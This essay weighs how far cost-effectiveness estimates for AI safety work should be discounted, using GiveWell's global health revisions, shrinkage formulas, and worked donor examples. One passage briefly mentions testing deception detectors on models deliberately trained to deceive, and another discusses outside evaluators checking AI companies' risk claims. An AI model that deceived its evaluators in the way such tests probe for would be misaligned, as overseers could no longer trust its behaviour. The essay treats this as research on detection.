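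His third correction is that birth rates in much of the world are already too low to keep the population steady, while many calculations assume it stays near the number the planet can support. Suppose the next generation has 8 billion people and each later generation is a fifth smaller than the one before. The total number of future people is then 8 billion ÷ 0.2, or 40 billion, even if no catastrophe ever happens. This total is 250,000 times smaller than 10^16, which lowers the value of Bostrom's reduction to 400 lives.

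The corrections for later risks and for population overlap. Both reduce the size of the future, so once one has removed most of it, the other has less left to remove. Dividing Bostrom's figure by 2 million and then by 250,000 would therefore correct too much.

The main reply is that risk may fall sharply after a dangerous period, perhaps because humanity learns to control its most dangerous technologies. Ord argues for a version of this view in *The Precipice* (2020). If later risk falls almost to zero, the first row of the table applies and Bostrom's figure is about right. Thorstad accepts that this would make reducing risk now very valuable, but in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he argues that the reasons for expecting such a fall are weak.

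The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that a calculation should not rest on a single assumption about later risk when nobody knows which assumption is right. Someone who gives the last row in the table a 99% chance of being right and the first row a 1% chance should value the reduction at 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 million, or about 1 million lives, nearly all of which come from the first row. That is a hundredth of Bostrom's figure and 20,000 times the pessimistic one.

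After this reply, the arithmetic is no longer in dispute. Thorstad identified an ambiguity about what the risk reduction covers, and anyone can confirm the effect of each correction with a calculator. The size of that effect, however, depends on the chance of a very long and safe future, which no data from this century could settle. The corrections also affect only the value assigned to a given reduction in risk. An estimate that counts only people alive today avoids most of them but still needs a figure for how much the work reduces risk.

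### Which errors a recheck could find

The causes of error in global health would be easier to find at the start of an AI safety estimate than at the end:

| Cause | Case in global health | How someone could find it in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | Deworming spreadsheet | Read the code or rerun the model |
| Selection | Nudge trials in journals | Recheck every programme considered, including rejected ones |
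| Untested assumption | Children who would get vitamin A anyway | Compare participants with similar people who did not take part |
| Poor data on delivery or use | Chlorine dispensers | Let outsiders check spending, attendance and later careers |
| Wrong effect on the final outcome | Bed nets and child deaths | Almost no direct test |

The arithmetic in AI safety estimates is at least as easy to check as in global health, if the estimators publish their models. Anyone can rerun Gan's calculation or question the ability settings in the student model without special access. Selection is harder to detect because someone has to go back to programmes that looked unpromising and measure them the same way as the favourites.

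The best way to test an assumption about careers would be to compare people who narrowly won a place on a programme with people who narrowly missed one, or to compare winners and losers of a lottery for places. Small programmes would need to combine many years of data. Such a study could show whether the programme produces extra researchers, but not whether their work was useful. Evaluators of technical assistance in global health have a similar problem.

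Delivery inside AI companies can also be checked, if the companies cooperate. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, capabilities research uses 64% of computing power before a cap and 19% afterwards. An audit could expose a company that labelled capabilities research as safety work, much as the independent surveys exposed the overcount of chlorine users. But it could not show how much the safety research reduced the chance of disaster.

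That final step is hard to test because it can't be repeated. GiveWell could look for an effect of bed nets by comparing thousands of children. In one version of Gan's model, extra safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. By the usual standards for a trial, detecting that difference would take about 200 worlds with the extra work and 200 without it. There is only one world, and if no catastrophe happens in it, both 25% and 14% remain plausible.

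Researchers can test intermediate steps in an estimate, such as whether a method for detecting deception works on a model they have deliberately trained to deceive. A failure would be a good reason to lower any estimate that relied on the method, but a success wouldn't show whether it works on more capable models or whether companies would use it.

### What an outside reviewer's agreement is worth

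Outsiders can also check a company's claim about the level of risk, which is different from how much good safety work does per dollar. For example, an AI company might report that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe, and an outside reviewer might agree. If the reviewer has seen only the published report, they will miss any weakness the company left out.

Better access would reduce that problem. Amodei proposes a law requiring frontier AI companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so the evaluators can check whether safety practices work as described. Lifland supports the idea.

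METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how reassuring its agreement with Anthropic can be. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the risk is low, and thinks METR would agree with Anthropic 90% of the time if the risk is low and 60% of the time if it is high. METR's agreement then raises the reader's confidence to only about 86%. If METR would have agreed only 10% of the time when the risk was high, its agreement would raise the reader's confidence to about 97%.

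## How far the global health record should lower confidence in AI safety estimates

Too few people have rechecked AI safety estimates for anyone to measure how wrong they usually are. The nearest substitute is the global health record, where estimates based on randomised trials and household surveys have been wrong by factors of 2 to 100. AI safety estimates have no trials behind their most important step, which suggests their errors are larger.

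### The argument from the harder case

The argument is sound about noise. When independent inputs are multiplied, the variances of their errors add on the log scale, so another uncertain step makes the total noisier. Suppose the checkable inputs to an AI safety estimate, such as costs and attendance, have a combined error of 0.4 in log10 units. If the effect on the risk of catastrophe has an error of 1.45, or a factor of 28, the total error is √(0.4² + 1.45²), or about 1.5. Measuring the checkable inputs perfectly would reduce it only to 1.45.

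But the range of 2 to 100 makes the global health record look worse than it is. The factor of nearly 100 came from errors in the DCP2 spreadsheet, and GiveWell's best estimate for deworming fell much less. A factor of about 2.5 is more typical of GiveWell's delivery grants.

The vitamin A and dispenser estimates fell mainly because the figures for deficiency, existing coverage and chlorine use were wrong, rather than because of problems with the trials. A trial can't supply those figures for a new place. Inputs that nobody had measured well were enough to make these two estimates 3.5 to 5 times too high, and AI safety estimates contain more such inputs.

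The argument also says nothing about direction, because noise alone makes estimates too low as often as too high.

AI safety estimates may look more stable than health estimates, as GiveWell's ratings for technical assistance did, because there is so little evidence for revising them. An estimate may stay the same for ten years only because nobody found a way to test it.

### Which causes carry over

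Arithmetic errors carry over almost unchanged, because people who build spreadsheets make mistakes whatever the subject.

Picking the option with the highest estimate also exaggerates the value of AI safety work, and by more than in global health because the errors are larger. If a donor picks the highest of ten estimates for equally good options, and the typical error is 0.4 orders of magnitude, that option looks about 4 times as good as it is. With an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, it looks about 200 times as good.

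AI safety estimates can also be too high because they overlook ways to fail, and this problem may be more serious for research than for bed nets. A safety technique prevents harm only if the research behind it is right and remains right for later models. The companies building those models also have to hear of the technique, choose to use it, and not have been about to discover it themselves. If an analyst assumes all five conditions hold when each has a 70% chance of holding, the estimate is about six times too high (1 ÷ 0.7⁵).

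Some AI safety work may do harm, for instance by making AI systems more capable as well as safer. In a comment on Karnofsky's 2011 GiveWell blog post, Toby Ord pointed out that some health programmes have negative effects too, which a log-normal distribution can't represent. If a project has a 60% chance of doing a certain amount of good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain.

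Other causes of downward revision depend on the field. The vitamin A deficiency rate in Nigeria has no bearing on AI research. Biased monitoring carries over only where an organisation measures its own results in a similar way, for example by asking its most loyal former students whether a course changed their careers. The upward revisions may not carry over either. New Incentives and Fortify Health became cheaper per person as they grew, but a research group that doubles in size may not lower its cost per useful finding.

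### How much of a high estimate survives

The shrinkage formula discounts an estimate more when its error is larger. Suppose options differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and someone estimates that an AI safety project is 100 times as good as the typical option. If the error is 0.4, the estimate gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.16), or 0.61, and falls to a median of about 17. If the error is 1.5, the weight is 0.1 and the median is about 1.6.

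The 0.4 is the spread of GiveWell's ten revisions, and GiveWell's stated uncertainty is similar. In a 2023 example, GiveWell rated bed nets in Uganda at 18x, with the middle half of plausible results between 7x and 27x. That range implies a standard deviation of 0.43 if the results are normally distributed on a log scale. Both figures cover only part of the possible error, because the revisions rarely included a new measurement of deaths, and GiveWell notes that its ranges can't show whether a model has the right structure.

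The 1.5 is an assumption, and nobody has the data to show whether the right figure is 1, 1.5 or 2. A figure of 1.5 means that about two thirds of estimates fall within a factor of 32 of the truth, in either direction. Ten independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 3, would produce that much error. So would a single step uncertain by a factor of 32, and the effect of research on catastrophic risk could easily be that uncertain.

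How far to lower an estimate depends as much on the prior as on the estimate's error. The next table shows the adjusted value of an estimate of 100 under three priors. Under the last, options ten times as good are always a tenth as common, and no option is worth less than half as much as the typical one.

| Prior | Error 0.4: median | Error 0.4: mean | Error 1.5: median | Error 1.5: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
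| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 17 | 21 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 53 | 76 | 4.1 | 26 |
| Heavier tail | 43 | 65 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

With the small error, most of the advantage remains under any of these priors. With the large error, the project is probably only slightly better than a typical one, but its mean value ranges from 3 to 26 depending on the prior. Under the wider priors, donors who go by the mean would be relying on a small chance that the project is exceptional.

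Under the first prior, a randomly chosen option has a mean value of 1.9 before any estimate, because a few good options pull the average up. A very noisy estimate of 100 raises the expected value only to 2.9.

Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* tries to measure how noise in forecasts grows over time instead of assuming it. It uses trials in development economics to compare statistical forecasts with what happened 1 to 20 years later. After correction for bias, the noise rose gradually and roughly in a straight line. The study then extends that line far beyond the data and shrinks each forecast towards a prior of no effect.

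A forecast keeps a tenth of its value when the variance of the noise is nine times that of the prior, and a hundredth when it is 99 times. The forecast should therefore take 11 times as long to fall to a hundredth of its value as to a tenth. The study's summary puts these points at 561 and 6,168 years, while its introduction puts them at 1,600 and 18,000. Both pairs fit the formula, but they differ threefold, which is a reason not to take either literally. Rethink Priorities itself describes the results as highly uncertain and sensitive to the choice of model.

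If noise grows in proportion to time, as both pairs imply, a forecast 20 years ahead keeps between three quarters and nine tenths of its value. Distance in time alone is therefore a weak reason to dismiss work on a catastrophe that might happen within decades. The heavier discount has to come from the lack of good evidence at the start, because AI safety estimates don't begin with measured trial results as the study's forecasts did. Time also becomes a serious problem for benefits that depend on the next million years.

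### Do opportunities look worse in every field?

Jonah Sinick claims that opportunities in every cause look worse on closer study, which goes further than the formula. If this is a general rule, donors should expect AI safety estimates to be noisy and also to fall with closer study.

But the claim rests on his experience at GiveWell and on figures from global health that include only one clear revision. Selection could also explain much of the pattern, since GiveWell tended to investigate charities that looked promising.

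Rosie Bettle, who researches global health at the donor network Founders Pledge, has also written that most things seem less cost-effective as researchers spend more hours on them. For example, Founders Pledge cut its rating of a media campaign to improve child survival, run by the charity DMI, from 12 times as good as cash transfers to 4 times. It counted only 30% of the effect because of doubts about the trial, and only 54% of that because results might differ elsewhere, which left 16%. Applying that to the older rating would give about 2 times, so the older rating must already have included some discount, or other inputs must have improved.

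Bettle also thought a figure of $657 for work against modern slavery was very optimistic. It came from weaker, observational evidence, and she expected most good programmes to find funding within a few years anyway, so a donation would mainly make the work happen sooner.

This evidence still comes from people in global health who start with promising ideas, but it suggests that first estimates differ from finished ones. GiveWell's lookbacks start from ratings that its staff had already studied and discounted, and some of those ratings later rose while others fell. The falls that Sinick and Bettle describe happened largely before that stage. Many AI safety estimates resemble a first look more than a finished GiveWell model, so comparing them with the lookbacks probably makes them seem more reliable than they are.

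The evidence therefore supports expecting an AI safety estimate to fall on closer study only if the estimate is rough and unusually high. Shrinkage may leave an ordinary or low estimate unchanged or raise it.

### Can large stakes outweigh the doubt?

A common reply is that the stakes are so high that lowering the estimates doesn't matter. GiveWell had met many people who argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones, because any imaginable chance of success would give them the highest expected value. For example, if AI safety looks 10,000 times as good as the typical option, it still looks 100 times as good after a hundredfold cut.

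This treats the correction as a fixed discount. Under the shrinkage formula, the cut grows with both the noise and the size of the claim:

| Estimate, as a multiple of the typical option | After a hundredfold cut | Median after shrinkage, error 0.4 | Median after shrinkage, error 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 270 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4,600 | 4.0 |

With an error of 1.5, the formula divides an estimate of 10,000 by about 4,000, leaving about 2.5. Making the original estimate 100 times larger raises the adjusted one by only 60%.

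Karnofsky made this point with a harsher model, in which the error is as large as the estimate. Someone who gives a claim of 1,000,000 units a 99.99% chance of being worthless may feel very cautious, but they are still valuing it at 100 units. In Karnofsky's model, the same claim is worth about a millionth of a unit.

A better version of the reply separates the stakes from the chance of affecting them. The number of people alive is well known. A telescope finds asteroids equally well whether the Earth holds eight thousand people or eight billion, so a large population is no reason to doubt the telescope. Donors who place a prior on the total good done mistakenly treat it as one. They should instead shrink the estimated reduction in risk, which is the uncertain part, and then multiply it by the stakes.

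Suppose someone estimates that a $10 million project would lower the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that is 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12.50 each. Bed nets cost about $5,500 per life saved. The donor now shrinks the estimate with an error of 1.5, but needs to know what a typical $10 million project achieves:

| Typical project's reduction in risk | Expected lives saved after shrinkage | Cost per life |
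|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 percentage points | about 23,000 | about $430 |
| 0.000001 percentage points | about 365 | about $27,000 |

In the first case the project is still about 13 times as good as bed nets, and in the second it is a fifth as good, even though the original estimate of 0.01 points is the same in both. High stakes can therefore justify AI safety work despite heavy shrinkage, but only if typical work in the field lowers the risk enough. Nobody has measured how much typical work lowers it, and we can't infer it from the estimate for the project.

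In Russell's model, allowing for one's own mistakes can greatly reduce the expected value of a bet with a tiny chance of success, but the reduction is always finite, so a large enough payoff outweighs it. The payoff can be enormous if donors count future generations, although Thorstad's corrections may remove most of it.

The chance of affecting the risk can also change over time. Dario Amodei wrote out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, years before he ran Anthropic. He said in the comments that he didn't expect ever to face a real choice between a charity that reduces existential risk and one that relieves poverty, because most of the proposed threats seemed to him too distant or too poorly understood to act on. Researchers can now run experiments on powerful AI systems, so that view is out of date for AI at least, and so would be a prior based on what safety work could achieve in 2011.

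### Less competition, missing benefits and better information

William MacAskill replied to Sinick that good opportunities are more likely to remain where fewer funders compete. A newcomer to global health who seems to have found something 100 times better has probably missed something, but a newcomer to a small field may be the first to look.

In the formula, less competition means a higher typical value, a wider prior, or both. Widening the prior from 0.5 to 1 raises the mean value of the noisy estimate from 3 to 26. But a field with few funders also has few people checking claims, which increases the error. If the prior's width and the error both double, the estimate gets the same weight as before. The reply also weakens as more money enters the field.

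Another reply is that estimates can leave out benefits as well as costs, as GiveWell's first model for Fortify Health did. Such omissions may be larger in a young field, where nobody yet knows which results will matter.

This is a good objection to cutting every AI safety estimate by a fixed amount, since the health record doesn't establish a downward bias of any particular size. It is a weaker objection to shrinkage, which assumes no bias. Unknown benefits are one more source of error. If most projects share them, perhaps because any project trains people who later do better work, they raise the value of the typical project without raising this one's value relative to it.

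The last reply is that noisy estimates are a reason to pay for more evidence and keep options open. MacAskill drew this lesson from the falling health estimates, though he noted that it depends on how much new evidence money can buy. Karnofsky made a similar point when he objected to taking estimates literally. People convinced that trying to control the weather had enormous expected value would see little reason to pay for a study of whether it worked.

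A donor can calculate how much a study is worth before funding it. Suppose a donor has $100 million and can fund either bed nets worth 10 units per dollar or a project whose noisy estimate of 100 has shrunk to a mean of 2.9. Nets have the higher expected value, but there is about a 5% chance that the project is really worth more than 10. If a study could reveal the project's true value before the donor chose, the expected good per dollar would rise from 10 to about 10.3, so the study would be worth up to about $3 million. GiveWell spent much less, about $926,000, on the surveys that revealed the low use of chlorine.

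No study of AI safety could reveal the true value, so real studies are worth less than one that did. Tracking people's careers can't measure what the research achieves. If most of the noise is there, donors may learn little by waiting for more evidence.

Information about the options that look best is the most useful. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggested trying hardest to prove that the leading option isn't as good as it seems. Optimism about uncertain options is useful when deciding what to investigate, but the final choice should count any remaining uncertainty against an option. For AI safety, that would favour small grants to speculative projects that can produce evidence, followed by stricter standards for large grants.

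### Ways to act on a doubtful estimate

The simplest response is to multiply every AI safety estimate by a fixed fraction. Karnofsky had seen people use 1%, 10% or 20%. A fixed fraction is easy to apply and check, but it doesn't depend on how noisy each estimate is. Founders Pledge's 16% is better because it comes from specific doubts about a particular trial, and others can dispute each doubt separately.

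Multiplying every estimate by a fixed fraction, such as 10%, also does nothing to fix bad incentives. Karnofsky argued that if donors fund whichever charity has the highest estimate, charities do best by choosing a cause with enormous theoretical value and disclosing little about their results. A discount that shrinks as the evidence improves gives charities a reason to collect data.

Some evaluators set a higher bar for options they have studied less. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) begins with one week of desk research on each cause and continues only if the cause looks at least ten times as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity. When the alternative is a GiveWell charity, this amounts to dividing the rough estimate by ten. The higher bar allows for the difference in research time, and a cause that narrowly passes gets more study before anyone spends much on it.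 But an estimate of 1,000 times passes more easily than one of 20 times, even if the larger estimate is far noisier.

Formal shrinkage accounts for noise but needs figures that nobody has. *Expected value estimates you can take somewhat literally* points out that evaluators concentrate on the most promising programmes, so they know little about the average one. Without that average, a donor can't tell whether an estimate should go down or up. Amodei thought the shrinkage formula was useful mainly for showing that unadjusted estimates mislead. He doubted that anyone could quantify the inputs well enough to rely on a precise result.

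The health researcher Noah Haber proposed that evaluators give each input a range, simulate the results, and rank programmes by a low percentile of those results, such as the 20th. GiveWell objected that its inputs already include sceptical adjustments, so this would correct for the same noise twice. That objection doesn't apply to an AI safety estimate built from unadjusted guesses. But ranking by a low percentile would also penalise a project for having a small chance of exceptional success, which may be the main reason to fund it.

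GiveWell adjusts the inputs because its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a final cost-effectiveness multiple is. For example, it discounts the deworming results heavily but barely discounts the trial results for malaria pills given during the rainy season. It admits that it doesn't know whether these adjustments make its estimates more accurate, since it can rarely observe the true values. AI safety estimators could adjust the number of extra researchers in the same way, but they would have far less evidence for judging how much a year of research affects catastrophic risk.

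Donors can avoid that step by using estimates only to rank projects within AI safety. If two training programmes produce similar researchers, an error in the value of a research year affects both equally and doesn't change their ranking. Nick Beckstead, commenting on a post by GiveWell, argued that even low-quality estimates could help donors initially screen efforts to reduce existential risk. He added that relying on gut feeling would be even less transparent, and GiveWell broadly agreed. But a ranking can't show whether the best AI safety programme is better than bed nets, and it can mislead if one estimate is much noisier than the others.

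The remaining approach is to rely on several kinds of argument. GiveWell considers expert opinion, the history of similar programmes, and the quality of the organisation, though it says it has no settled way to weigh these. Sinick defended detailed calculations for catastrophic risks in 2011, but by 2013 he favoured spending more time on considerations like these.

Several arguments support an estimate better than one only if they can be wrong independently. Averaging four independent estimates of 100, each with an error of 1.5, cuts the error to 0.75 and raises the median after shrinkage from 1.6 to 4.1. The median stays close to 1.6 if all four estimates depend on the same guess about how dangerous AI will be.

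### One choice, three answers

In this invented example, a donor can fund bed nets, an AI safety fellowship or a speculative research project. GiveWell rates the nets at 10x, after its own sceptical adjustments. The fellowship's estimate is 80x. The fellowship has compared the careers of applicants it narrowly accepted with those of applicants it narrowly rejected, and the donor puts the estimate's error at 0.5. The research project's estimate is 500x, with an error of 1.5.

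The donor tries three of the responses. For shrinkage, the donor assumes a typical AI safety project is worth 1x, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across projects, and compares the means.

| Response | Bed nets | Fellowship | Research project | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply AI safety estimates by 1% | 10x | 0.8x | 5x | Bed nets |
| Require ten times the nets' rating, or 100x | | Fails at 80x | Passes at 500x | Research project |
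| Formal shrinkage | 10x | 12x | 3.4x | Fellowship |

The fixed discount and the higher bar both rank the research project above the fellowship, because neither accounts for how noisy the estimates are. They give different results for nets because the fixed discount divides by 100 and the higher bar in effect divides by 10. Shrinkage reverses the order of the two AI safety projects, because the fellowship's better evidence outweighs the research project's higher estimate.

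The fellowship's lead over nets is fragile. Its median after shrinkage is only 9x, so the lead comes from the chance that the fellowship is much better than expected. If a typical AI safety project is worth 0.1x instead of 1x, the fellowship falls to about 4x, well below nets. If it is worth 10x, the fellowship rises to 39x and the research project to 27x, both above nets.

The order of the two AI safety projects is more stable. The fellowship stays ahead in all of those cases, and also when the prior's standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.5. The research project takes the lead, at about 440x to the fellowship's 94x, only if the donor widens the standard deviation to 1.5, because the donor is then assuming that projects thousands of times as good as the typical one are fairly common.
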